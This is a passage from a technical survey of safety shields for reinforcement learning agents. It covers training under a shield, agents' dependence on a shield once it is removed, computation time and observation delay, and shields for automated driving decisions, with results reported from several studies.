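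Training with a shield does not always improve an agent's later performance under it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents in a two-player version of the game Snake, with a probabilistic shield against collisions active in every test game. A simple Q-learning agent won 96 of 100 games if it had trained with the shield and 54 if it had not. In another experiment, agents with neural networks each played 1,000 test games. The one trained without the shield won 913, and those trained with it won between 906 and 925. The simple agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to recognize collisions, and the games it lost in training probably just distorted its estimates. The networks received the map and the positions of both snakes, so they could learn to avoid collisions themselves, which would leave a later shield little to correct.

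Adding a shield only at deployment may be enough if safety is the only goal. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter added after training raised the number of policies that passed a safety certification from 78 to 114 out of 120.

A theorem supports training and deploying with the same shield as a good default. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that the best policy trained and deployed behind a "perfect" filter, the counterpart of a maximally permissive shield, earns as much reward as the best safe policy for the original task. The learner needs no information about the filter.

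The theorem covers the end result of learning, not its speed. It also requires a perfect filter, whereas a shield built from a coarse abstraction forbids some safe actions that the best policy may need. The theorem applies only to a policy that keeps running with the filter, so it gives no reason to expect the policy to be safe without the filter.

### Does a shield speed up learning?

Könighofer and colleagues argue that shielding often reduces the number of samples an agent needs, because the shield leaves fewer actions to explore and fewer episodes end early in an accident. They argue that both effects matter most when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives any.

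*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) contains the most detailed test. It uses six grid worlds that hide part of the state from the agent. In one, a rover receives only noisy information about its position and battery level. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. It needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield also keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal.

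Carr and colleagues explain the effect on exploration with an environment that has three regions. The first is a harmless dead end, the second leads safely to the goal, and the third also offers a reward but carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the second region in only a third of its episodes, and it may learn to prefer the third region if the path to the reward is shorter there. The shield allows the agent to enter only the second region, so it learns about the route it should take in every episode.

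But a smaller search space does not always help. In the grid world Evade, where the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, the shield improved learning only marginally. It often blocked no actions, and those it did block rarely led to a collision when the unshielded agent took them.

A shield can also block too many actions. In Könighofer and colleagues' simulation of a delivery drone in wind, drones with risk limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a zero-risk shield. The zero-risk shield blocked the most actions, including those on the best route. The unshielded drone could use that route but crashed more often while learning.

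Without a shield, crashes can end episodes early. In Carr and colleagues' Obstacle world, a maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average. REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm that learns only from completed episodes, therefore gets successes instead of failures from episodes early in training.

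It also makes comparisons by episode misleading, because a shielded episode contains more experience. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by comparing agents after equal numbers of steps, and its shielded agents still earned more reward during training. Carr and colleagues gave REINFORCE a fixed number of episodes but limited their other algorithms by steps. Those other algorithms also learned faster with a shield, although two variants of deep Q-learning still had trouble finding the best policy.

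A shield prevents an episode from ending prematurely only when its rule covers the cause. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learner planned the path of a drifting car while a filter enforced the car's physical limits. Training converged faster with the filter, but early episodes still ended prematurely because the car strayed too far from its path.

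The evidence on whether shields help with sparse rewards is mixed. In the Avoid world, an unshielded agent settled in a corner out of the patrolling robots' reach and never found the goal. Its average reward was −100, while the best policy earns +991. Evade also has very sparse rewards, but the shield did little there. Random play reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. A shield does not steer the agent towards a goal, so it helps most when danger is the main obstacle to the reward.

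Another delivery-drone simulation by Könighofer and colleagues fits this pattern. The drone had to deliver packages on a grid it shared with a second drone, and the shield's model assumed the second drone was trying to collide with it. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned the delivery in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions. Pranger and Könighofer report a stronger result on a grid with a patrolling adversary, where the unshielded agent had not learned to avoid capture at all by the end of training. On a slippery path beside lava, their unshielded agent learned to reach the goal but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

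In all these comparisons, only the shielded agent has an engineer's model of the environment. To test how much of the benefit comes from the information alone, Carr and colleagues gave some agents the shield's list of possible current states without blocking any actions. This helped, but less than the shield did. When they made the worlds fully visible, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six even without a shield, so much of the shield's advantage depended on how hard the original tasks were.

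The choice of baseline also matters. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate earlier comparisons between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning. They found that some of these comparisons had given the safe method easier starting positions or tuned only its settings. After they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

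### What the agent does not learn

An agent that never experiences danger may not learn to avoid it. If the corridor robot trains behind a pre-emptive shield and starts with a high value estimate for a forbidden acceleration, that estimate never falls because the robot never tries the action. Once the shield is removed, the robot accelerates at the first opportunity and hits the wall. A post-posed shield can cause the same problem if the learner attributes each outcome to the action it requested, even when the shield replaced that action, and receives no penalty for requesting forbidden ones.

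The Snake experiments measured the effect by training the following agents differently, then having each play 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off. An "informed" shield also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. The percentage is the highest risk the shield allowed in training.

| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
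| Shield, 1% | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 925 | 741 |

With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer times, while the one trained with an ordinary shield won 208 fewer times. Penalizing actions that could lead to a collision some steps later reduced this dependence but did not remove it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that these penalties came too early to be instructive, whereas an unshielded agent is penalized at the collision itself.

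Könighofer and colleagues list the same concern as a drawback of shielding, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task. A shield may also shift risk to events that its rule does not cover. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter kept simulated cars away from obstacles, but cars trained with it hit the curb more often than cars trained without it, both in training and in testing.

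Sometimes the shield obstructs the task. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* reports that 4 of 10 training runs stalled because the shield changed many different requested actions to the same action, so the learner could not distinguish them. Penalizing corrections solved the problem.

### Hamilton and colleagues' ablations

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest study of dependence, with 880 agents. They used run time assurance, an aerospace term for a filter that monitors a controller's commands and replaces unsafe ones, much as a post-posed shield does. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a maximum speed and a stricter speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. The learning algorithms were on-policy PPO and off-policy SAC. For each configuration,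 the researchers trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested every trained policy with and without the filter.

They define an agent as dependent if its performance drops significantly when the filter is off, and they conclude that agents sometimes become dependent. In two-dimensional docking with PPO and one type of filter, agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did about as well with the filter on (89%) as with it off (92%). Results also differed between agents that shared everything except the random seed, so a single successful training run is weak evidence that a method avoids dependence.

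The type of filter mattered as well. The filter in these tests simulated a backup controller at every step to find out whether the spacecraft could still be kept safe. Another type used a safe set that the researchers had defined in advance. Both handed control to the backup controller only when an action would otherwise leave the safe states. With the predefined set, two-dimensional docking with PPO gave these results:

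| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, credit to executed action | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents that trained with the filter and no penalty could still dock with the filter off, but they exceeded a speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. The penalty reduced these violations almost equally well with and without a filter in training. The filter raised the docking rate and made training itself safer. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more than safe exploration. If exploration must be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions.

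The last row shows a credit assignment problem that Krasowski and colleagues also found with PPO. The problem also appeared on the pendulum, where agents that learned from the executed action kept it balanced for the full 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 steps on average with the filter off.

Agents docked earlier in training when the filter adjusted each command slightly instead of handing over to a backup controller at the last moment, but they needed more samples to reach a high return. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of situations that agents experience under such filters.

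Their finding that PPO benefited more than SAC from training with a filter may not carry over to other tasks. SAC hardly ever docked in two dimensions under any arrangement, and the designers of the docking tasks had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, report the opposite. Their agents chose both a command and how long to hold it, and a filter intervened when the predicted next state was unsafe. On the pendulum, PPO either updated its commands as often as possible or triggered the filter constantly, while SAC and deep Q-learning learned to hold commands about four times as long. The filter carried a large but rare penalty, and Haroon and colleagues argue that off-policy algorithms such as these make better use of rare events because they store and reuse past experience.

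### When the shield can come off

There are practical reasons to remove a shield. It may be too cautious, the robot's computer may be too slow for it, or its state estimates may be too noisy. Carr and colleagues tested two ways of doing so, using agents that had trained under the shield for 1,000 episodes. One was to switch it off at once. The other was to apply it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so that the agent sometimes took a forbidden action and received the penalty for its consequences. The table gives violations per 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode:

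| Arrangement | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining training episodes. The gradual version worked far better, probably because the agents were exposed to danger gradually, while already behaving well most of the time. It still required 27 real violations, which hardly matter in a simulator but may be too many on hardware. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) uses the reverse schedule. In one of its test environments, the shield is off at first, then on in every other episode, and finally on in all of them. The agent experiences danger at the start, but this schedule is also suitable only where early accidents are harmless.

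A physical robot can also run without the filter used to train it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter that corrected unsafe commands and a reward that favoured safe ones. The physical robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This shows that a policy can learn much of a safety rule when the training signal includes it. However, the filter's guarantee no longer applies, because nothing checks the policy's commands.

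Whether a shield can be removed after training therefore depends partly on whether the agent was penalized for requesting forbidden actions, or experienced some of their consequences, instead of just having its actions corrected. It also depends on how much harm a violation would do. Five violations in 5,000 episodes may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into furniture, but not for a car among pedestrians. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that where safety must be guaranteed, the shield has to stay on after deployment, however the agent was trained.

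Engineers can test whether a policy depends on its shield by running it without the shield in simulation and counting rule violations and completed tasks. The override rate gives a first indication, because if it is zero in a set of tests, removing the shield would have changed nothing in those tests. In Haroon and colleagues' main experiments, the SAC agents reached the point where they never triggered the filter. But when the researchers changed the mass of the simulated systems by up to 30% or added disturbances, the filter had to make corrections that the learned policy could not make by itself.

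## Computation time, control rates and delay

A shield that stays on after training has to return its answer before the robot acts at each decision step. It requires computation beforehand, memory on the robot's computer, and further computation for the query at each step. Only the query has a deadline, unless the engineers also want to change the shield while the robot runs. Reducing one of these three requirements often increases another.

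### Tables of safe actions

The simplest shield is a table that lists the allowed actions for every state of the solved game. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) computed shields for the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield corrects the driver of one car. Each car's distance from the crossing ranges from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and its speed from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. With 51 distances and 21 speeds, one car has 1,071 possible combinations, and two cars have 1,071², or about 1.15 million.

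Looking up a state in such a table is fast because the program can calculate where the entry is. If d₁ and d₂ number the two distances from 0 to 50, and v₁ and v₂ number the speeds from 0 to 20, the position in the table is

((d₁ · 21 + v₁) · 51 + d₂) · 21 + v₂.

A query therefore takes three multiplications, three additions and one read from memory, however long the shield took to compute.

The table itself grows exponentially with the number of variables, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, gives a computing time of 1.5 seconds for the two cars, on a computer with an AMD Ryzen 9 5900 processor and 32 GB of memory. The other rows below extrapolate from this, assuming the same time per state and one byte per entry:

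| Cars | States | Storage | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 million | 1.1 MB | 1.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 GB | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 TB | 20 days |

Calculating the position for four cars takes only four more multiplications than for two, so the other two computational demands become prohibitive first. Very large tables may also slow down the query. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) warn of significant delays from look-ups in a huge database, although they do not time such look-ups in their experiments. The TempestPy library lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces, as Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge.

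Engineers can avoid some of this growth by splitting the problem. For a simulated car park, Cano Córdoba uses a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, and the car may take only actions that all these shields allow. The model then needs to include only one pedestrian. But the proof no longer guarantees that an allowed action exists, since the car might have to brake for one pedestrian and accelerate for another. No such conflict occurred in the experiments, where hard braking at low speed was nearly always safe.

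### Making the table smaller

Neighbouring states often have the same allowed actions, so a shield can store them together. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells, solves the game, and merges cells with identical entries into larger boxes. It stores the boxes as a decision tree, a series of comparisons such as "is the speed below 3?" that ends in a list of allowed actions. The smaller shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

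| Model | Cells | Time to compute | Boxes after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

Computing time depends on more than the number of cells. The voltage converter has a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long, largely because its actions have random outcomes and the tool simulated each sample point 20 times. Like the group's earlier shields, these were computed from sampled transitions and have no safety proof. No violations occurred in 10,000 shielded test runs per model.

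A better choice of variables can reduce computation even more. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and speed instead of its height and speed, the tool needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging reduced the cells to 79 boxes. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states fits a coarse grid much better. With the original variables, a coarser grid rules out more actions than necessary or leaves no safe action at all.

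### Computing the shield during the run

A shield can avoid a large table by analysing each situation as it arises, but it must then do the computation when time is shortest. Goodall and Belardinelli measured how many simulated steps per second their program completed when it ran a model checker, a program that computes the risk of a violation, at every decision. On a small video-streaming model, the speed fell from about 2,600 steps per second without the check to 1,300 with an exact check and 90 with a statistical one. On a larger Pac-Man game, it fell from 2,600 to 250 with the exact check and 27 with the statistical one. At 27 steps per second, each step takes 37 milliseconds, which would be too slow for a controller running at 100 steps per second.

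Online shielding, the method of Könighofer and colleagues, starts the computation early. It suits robots that make a decision only occasionally, such as a service robot that chooses a corridor at each junction and then drives along it. While the robot drives, the program analyses the choices at the next junction, as follows:

1. The program lists every position that the other robots could occupy when this robot arrives, with the probability of each.
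2. From each of these positions, it follows all possible movements for a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon.
3. For each corridor the robot could choose next, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon.
4. It blocks a corridor if this risk is too high compared with the risk of the safest corridor.

The last comparison uses a number δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows a corridor if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk among the available corridors. For example, with δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 2%, it allows corridors with a risk of up to 4%. The shield always allows the safest corridor, so the robot has at least one option even when every corridor is dangerous.

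A corridor's risk is an average over the positions the other robots may occupy when the robot arrives. If another robot turns left while the computation is running, the program can discard the futures in which that robot turned right and recompute the risks. This takes little computation because the program can reuse much of its earlier work.

The experiments again used two-player Snake, with a decision at each crossing. The researchers timed 200 computations for each setting on an Intel i7-4700MQ laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was under a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. At nearly 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, but increasing the snakes' length from 10 to 15 made little difference.

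For comparison, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites a shield that Jansen and co-authors precomputed for a similar game, which took about six hours to compute on a standard notebook with a horizon of only 10 steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the six hours covered every state the game could reach and later queries needed only a look-up, whereas the online shield repeats its computation at every crossing. Online shielding saves computation when the robot visits only a small fraction of the possible states, or when the environment is not known in advance.

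The main weakness of online shielding is that its computing time has no upper limit. The robot may reach the junction before the answer is ready, so the method is suitable only where the robot can safely wait. A service robot can usually stop at the end of a corridor, but a car on a motorway cannot. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends the method for settings where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computation, but a particular computation may still finish late. If every state requires a decision, the method probably fails altogether, because there is almost no time between decisions and there are many more futures to analyse.

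### Skipping checks where the policy is proved safe

Another way to save time is to run the shield only where the policy might make a mistake. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to steer an agent past obstacles in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional world. A conventional shield changed only 5% to 11% of the agent's actions, but it had to check all of them, so computation took 31 to 40 times as long as without a shield. Each query to the conventional shield takes much more computation than a look-up because the shield works on continuous inputs and evaluates 1,000 temporal-logic formulas.

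Their method divides the space of possible inputs into boxes. A sampling program keeps splitting these boxes until it finds no unsafe decisions in a box or gives up and marks the box as unsafe. Marabou, a program that can prove properties of neural networks, then checks each apparently safe box for unsafe decisions that sampling missed, and any box containing one is also marked as unsafe. In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, so many that checking whether the current input lay in one of them took considerable time. A clustering step merges them into fewer, larger boxes. These still contain every unsafe input but may also include some safe ones, for which the shield runs unnecessarily.

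While the agent runs, the program only checks whether the current input lies in one of the merged boxes, and calls the shield if it does. The table shows the range over five trained policies per task. The overhead is the computing time relative to the same policy without a shield, measured on a commercial laptop.

| Task | Overhead, shield always on | Overhead, shield on when needed | Steps with shield on |
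|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 29–45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

The method requires a long computation beforehand. For Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors and 448 GB of memory, while computing the shield took less than 3 seconds. In Mapless Navigation, a robot must find a target in an unknown arena using only its own sensors. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for this task to save time, so the regions where the shield was off were only probably safe.

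The five selected Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs that led each of them to take an unsafe action.

The method reduces only the average computing time, which can save energy or free the processor for other work. In an unsafe region the shield still runs at every step, so the robot's computer must be fast enough to run the full shield by the deadline. The overheads are also ratios, not absolute times. If a small network needs 0.1 milliseconds, 40 times as long is still only 4 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for many robots. Each proof applies to one fixed network, and further training invalidates it, but online shielding can be used throughout training because its analysis does not depend on the policy.

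### Decision steps and motor commands

Robots commonly have several layers of control. A motor controller adjusts forces or speeds tens to hundreds of times a second, while a higher layer makes less frequent decisions, such as whether to brake or enter a corridor. Most automaton-based shields check only the higher layer's decisions. The CARLA shields check two decisions a second, the bouncing-ball shield checks ten, and the online shield checks one per corridor.

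The main reason is that shorter steps need a finer grid. In the CARLA model, braking reduces the speed by 2 metres per second every second. Over one decision step of 0.5 seconds, this is 1 metre per second, exactly one speed interval. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the reduction would be only 0.02 metres per second. A worst-case model with the same intervals would have to allow for the speed staying in its interval at every step, so it could never guarantee that the car stops. The intervals would have to be 50 times smaller to avoid this. Because the table covers two distances and two speeds, it would then have 50⁴ (about 6 million) times as many states.

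Shorter time steps also reduce how far ahead a shield with a limited horizon can plan. Seventeen steps cover 8.5 seconds at two decisions per second, but only 0.17 seconds at 100 decisions per second.

Computing the policy's output may leave little time for a shield. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), learned policies controlled real robots at 30 commands a second in one task and 20 in another. On a computer with an RTX 4090D graphics card, computing an output took on average 28 of the 33 milliseconds available per command in the first task and 38 of 50 in the second. That would have left about 5 or 12 milliseconds for a shield that had to finish in the same interval. But each output was a sequence of commands, and the robot executed 16 or 24 of them before using a new sequence. Executing them took between half a second and just over a second, which is similar to the decision step of many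 shields. A shield could check a whole sequence at once if its model covered everything that might happen while the robot carried it out. Filters for continuous actions face tighter limits, because many of them solve an optimization problem at every step.

Long decision steps also carry a risk, because the robot cannot correct its course until the next decision. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the interval between commands at 0.40 seconds on a simulated pendulum, their filter intervened in 80.6% of steps, and a conventional backup controller was in control most of the time. An agent that could choose each interval averaged almost the same, 0.396 seconds, by acting quickly when necessary and waiting when it was safe. *TARC* (2025) similarly reduced how often physical robots had to make decisions. A radio-controlled car and a four-legged robot performed as well as with fast fixed-rate controllers,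 or better, at less than half the control rate. However, TARC has no explicit safety rule, so nothing makes the robot decide sooner in a dangerous situation unless the reward penalizes that danger.

A shield that checks only the upper layer relies on three assumptions about the layer below:

- By the next decision, the robot must be in one of the states that the model predicts for the chosen action. If "brake" means a loss of 1 metre per second in the model, the motor controller has to achieve this on a wet road as well.
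- The robot must not break the rule between two decisions. At 20 metres per second, a car passes through five 2-metre cells in half a second. A model that looks only at the last cell would miss an obstacle in the third.
- The decisions must come at the times the model assumes. When Brorholt and colleagues let the interval in the bouncing-ball model vary between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds instead of fixing it at 0.1, they obtained a slightly different shield.

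Engineers can make these assumptions easier to meet by building a margin into the model. The CARLA model overestimates how fast cars accelerate and underestimates how well they brake, which makes the shield more cautious.

### Acting on old information

*The Open Ant* (2026) explains that a typical simulator pauses between an observation and the next action, so the agent always acts on current information. On a physical robot, the world keeps changing while the robot senses and computes. *RT-HCP* (2025) deals with robots whose onboard computers are so limited that computing a single action takes several control steps. A shield that is safe in a simulator may therefore be unsafe on a robot because its information is out of date.

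Cano Córdoba and colleagues build the delay into the safety game. If the delay is three steps, the shield receives the state from three steps ago. It can calculate its own car's present state from that and the actions the car has chosen since. The other car's actions are unknown, so the shield must consider every state that car may have reached.

For example, suppose the last observation shows the other car 40 metres from the crossing at 10 metres per second. In each half-second step, it may have accelerated or braked at 2 metres per second squared, or coasted. The possible states spread out as follows (before rounding to the grid):

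| Delay | Possible distance from crossing | Possible speed | Possible action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 10 m/s | 1 |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 34.75–35.25 m | 9–11 m/s | 3 |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 29–31 m | 8–12 m/s | 9 |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 22.75–27.25 m | 7–13 m/s | 27 |

Suppose the other car has coasted for three steps. It is now 25 metres away and needs at least 2.1 seconds to reach the crossing. But the delayed shield must allow for the car having accelerated throughout, in which case it could arrive in 1.6 seconds. The shield may therefore stop its own car from crossing when a shield with current information would let it cross.

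A delayed shield must choose an action that is safe in every state the system might currently be in, which is a stronger condition than each of those states having a safe action. If the other car has accelerated, the only safe action may be to brake, and if it has braked, the only safe action may be to clear the crossing quickly. A shield with current information can handle either case, but a delayed shield has no action that is safe in both, so it must prevent this situation from arising. Keeping far from danger is not always enough to do this. Cano Córdoba proves that, for any delay, there are games with states that are arbitrarily many steps from the nearest violation but from which a delayed shield cannot guarantee safety. If the environment has only one possible move in every state, the shield can calculate the current state exactly and the delay does no harm.

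The list of recent actions makes the game larger. With three possible actions per step, a delay of three steps gives 27 possible lists for each observed state, or up to 31 million combinations in the two-car game. The algorithm by Chen and co-authors limits the work by solving the game first with no delay, then with a one-step delay, and so on. If the car cannot stay safe from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard that state before the next round.

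Even so, the computing time for the two-car shield rose from 1.5 seconds without delay to 13, 48 and 167 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. For a second scenario, with pedestrians at a crosswalk, the times were 0.8, 9, 34 and 119 seconds. Each step of delay after the first multiplied the time by about 3.5. This is another reason to avoid short decision steps, since they divide the same delay into more steps. A half-second delay is one step in this model, but it would be ten if the shield checked decisions every 0.05 seconds. If the computing time kept growing at the same rate, a ten-step delay would take about 12 days, even without a finer grid.

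In CARLA, the shields with longer delays made the car brake earlier and intervened for longer. They also switched on and off several times during a single approach, because each time they responded to the worst case and the other car then behaved less dangerously. No collisions occurred in any of the scenarios tested. The driver was CARLA's standard automated driver, modified to be more reckless, rather than a reinforcement learner, so the experiment shows that the shield can correct a bad driver despite delays, but not how delays affect learning under a shield.

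A simpler experiment measured the drawbacks of this caution in a grid world, where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. The researchers averaged the results over 100 games of 2,000 steps. The post-posed shield in the table replaced each unsafe action with the action expected to leave the robot furthest from a violation.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
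| Treasures, pre-emptive shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, post-posed shield | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions, post-posed shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% to 40% fewer treasures than with no delay. The first step of delay caused the largest loss. The override rate of the post-posed shield rose only from 4.5% to 6.1%, so anyone judging by that rate alone would underestimate the delay's effect on performance.

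The guarantee holds only if the real delay, including the time for sensing, communication and computation (and the shield's own query), never exceeds the delay in the model. The grid can also undermine the guarantee. In the pedestrian scenario, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to discretization errors. Such errors arise easily on this grid because a car moving at 1 metre per second covers only a quarter of a 2-metre cell per step. The car never broke the safety rule in these tests, but the proof does not guarantee this result, because it covers only states in which the shield still has a safe action. Cano Córdoba expects a finer grid to make these cases negligible, but it would also make the shield slower to compute and larger to store.

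## Driving decisions

The two-car shields in CARLA corrected a driver that did not learn. Other researchers have placed shields around simulated cars that learn to drive, beginning with a small example by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2017. Driving suits shields because the learner usually picks from a few manoeuvres, such as keeping lane, changing lane, accelerating and braking, so the shield has few actions to check. Lower-level controllers handle the steering and pedals.

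Many traffic rules also state what a driver must always or never do, so engineers can write them in temporal logic. "Always keep a safe distance" becomes G (gap ≥ d), and "change lane only if the gaps in the new lane are safe" becomes G (change → front gap safe ∧ rear gap safe). In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) point out that regulators' requirements could take this form too.

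### From a safe distance to forbidden manoeuvres

The safe distance depends on the speeds of both cars. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, calculate it as

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + v_f · t,

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l the speed of the leading car, a the maximum deceleration of both, and t the reaction time. The first term is the difference between the two braking distances, and the second is how far the following car travels before it starts to brake. They set t to 0.32 seconds and a to 11.5 metres per second squared, a typical value for a mid-size car. A car at 30 metres per second behind one at 25 then needs a gap of 21.6 metres.

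A shield has to look further ahead, because the learner's next manoeuvre takes time and the car in front may brake while it lasts. Suppose the learner decides once a second and can choose between four accelerations. In the worst case, the leading car brakes fully at once and stops after 27.2 metres. The learner's car first completes its manoeuvre, then reacts and brakes fully. It must stop behind the other car, which gives these minimum gaps:

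| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 1 s | Distance until the car stops | Gap needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 32 m/s | 85.8 m | 58.6 m |
| 0 | 30 m/s | 78.7 m | 51.6 m |
| −2 | 28 m/s | 72.0 m | 44.9 m |
| −4 | 26 m/s | 65.7 m | 38.5 m |

If the gap is 50 metres, the shield forbids both accelerating and holding speed, so the learner can choose only between the two kinds of braking. At 30 metres, the shield forbids all four actions, although immediate full braking would still prevent a crash. A driving shield therefore needs a fail-safe manoeuvre for when it has forbidden all the learner's normal actions.

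For a lane change, the shield must also consider the car behind in the next lane. Suppose that car is travelling at 35 metres per second and the lane change takes two seconds. By the same formula, it must be at least 25.3 metres behind when the learner's car arrives. If it holds its speed, it closes 10 metres during the lane change, so the gap at the start must be at least 35.3 metres. If it may also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 53.5 metres. The engineer's assumption about the other driver therefore determines whether the shield allows the lane change at a gap of 45 metres.

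### Walls and predictable traffic

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that drove clockwise around a block with no other traffic. The car moved through a 480 × 480 pixel image at 3 pixels per step, turning by at most 7.5 degrees each time. A deep Q-network chose one of eight headings. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The experiment showed that a shield can work with a neural network, but this shield's rule covered only walls.

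In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) added other cars but modelled them as fully predictable. They used Highway, a simplified traffic simulator, with two or three lanes. The learner, a masked version of PPO, could change lane, accelerate, brake or do nothing. A pre-emptive shield enforced a 20-metre distance from other cars and allowed no risk over an unlimited horizon.

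Their main interest was in explaining the shield to people. With three lanes and a variable speed, the shield was a table of 232,216 entries, which gives a reader no reason why a manoeuvre is forbidden. A decision tree that reproduces the table exactly still has 555 nodes. Rieder and colleagues instead split the explanation into levels:

- A tree of 57 nodes sorts situations into safe (every action is allowed), critical (only some are), dangerous (every action is too risky) and unsafe (the car has already broken the rule).
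- A second tree, with 45 nodes on average, covers only situations like the current one and gives the allowed actions. It asks, for example, how much distance would remain if the car accelerated.
- For a forbidden action, a third diagram shows the most likely sequences of events that end in a violation even if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards.

Rieder and colleagues judge how understandable the trees are by their size alone, and leave a test with human readers to future work.

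They also compared shielded training with ordinary PPO, averaging five runs of each. In the scenario with three lanes and variable speed, the shielded car still crashed a few times because the model did not match the simulator exactly. The fixed distance of 20 metres is another weakness. The learner's car could reach 29 metres per second, and at that speed, behind a car going 20 metres per second, the braking formula requires 28.5 metres. A distance of 20 metres is enough only if the car in front does not brake hard.

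### Intersections with random road users

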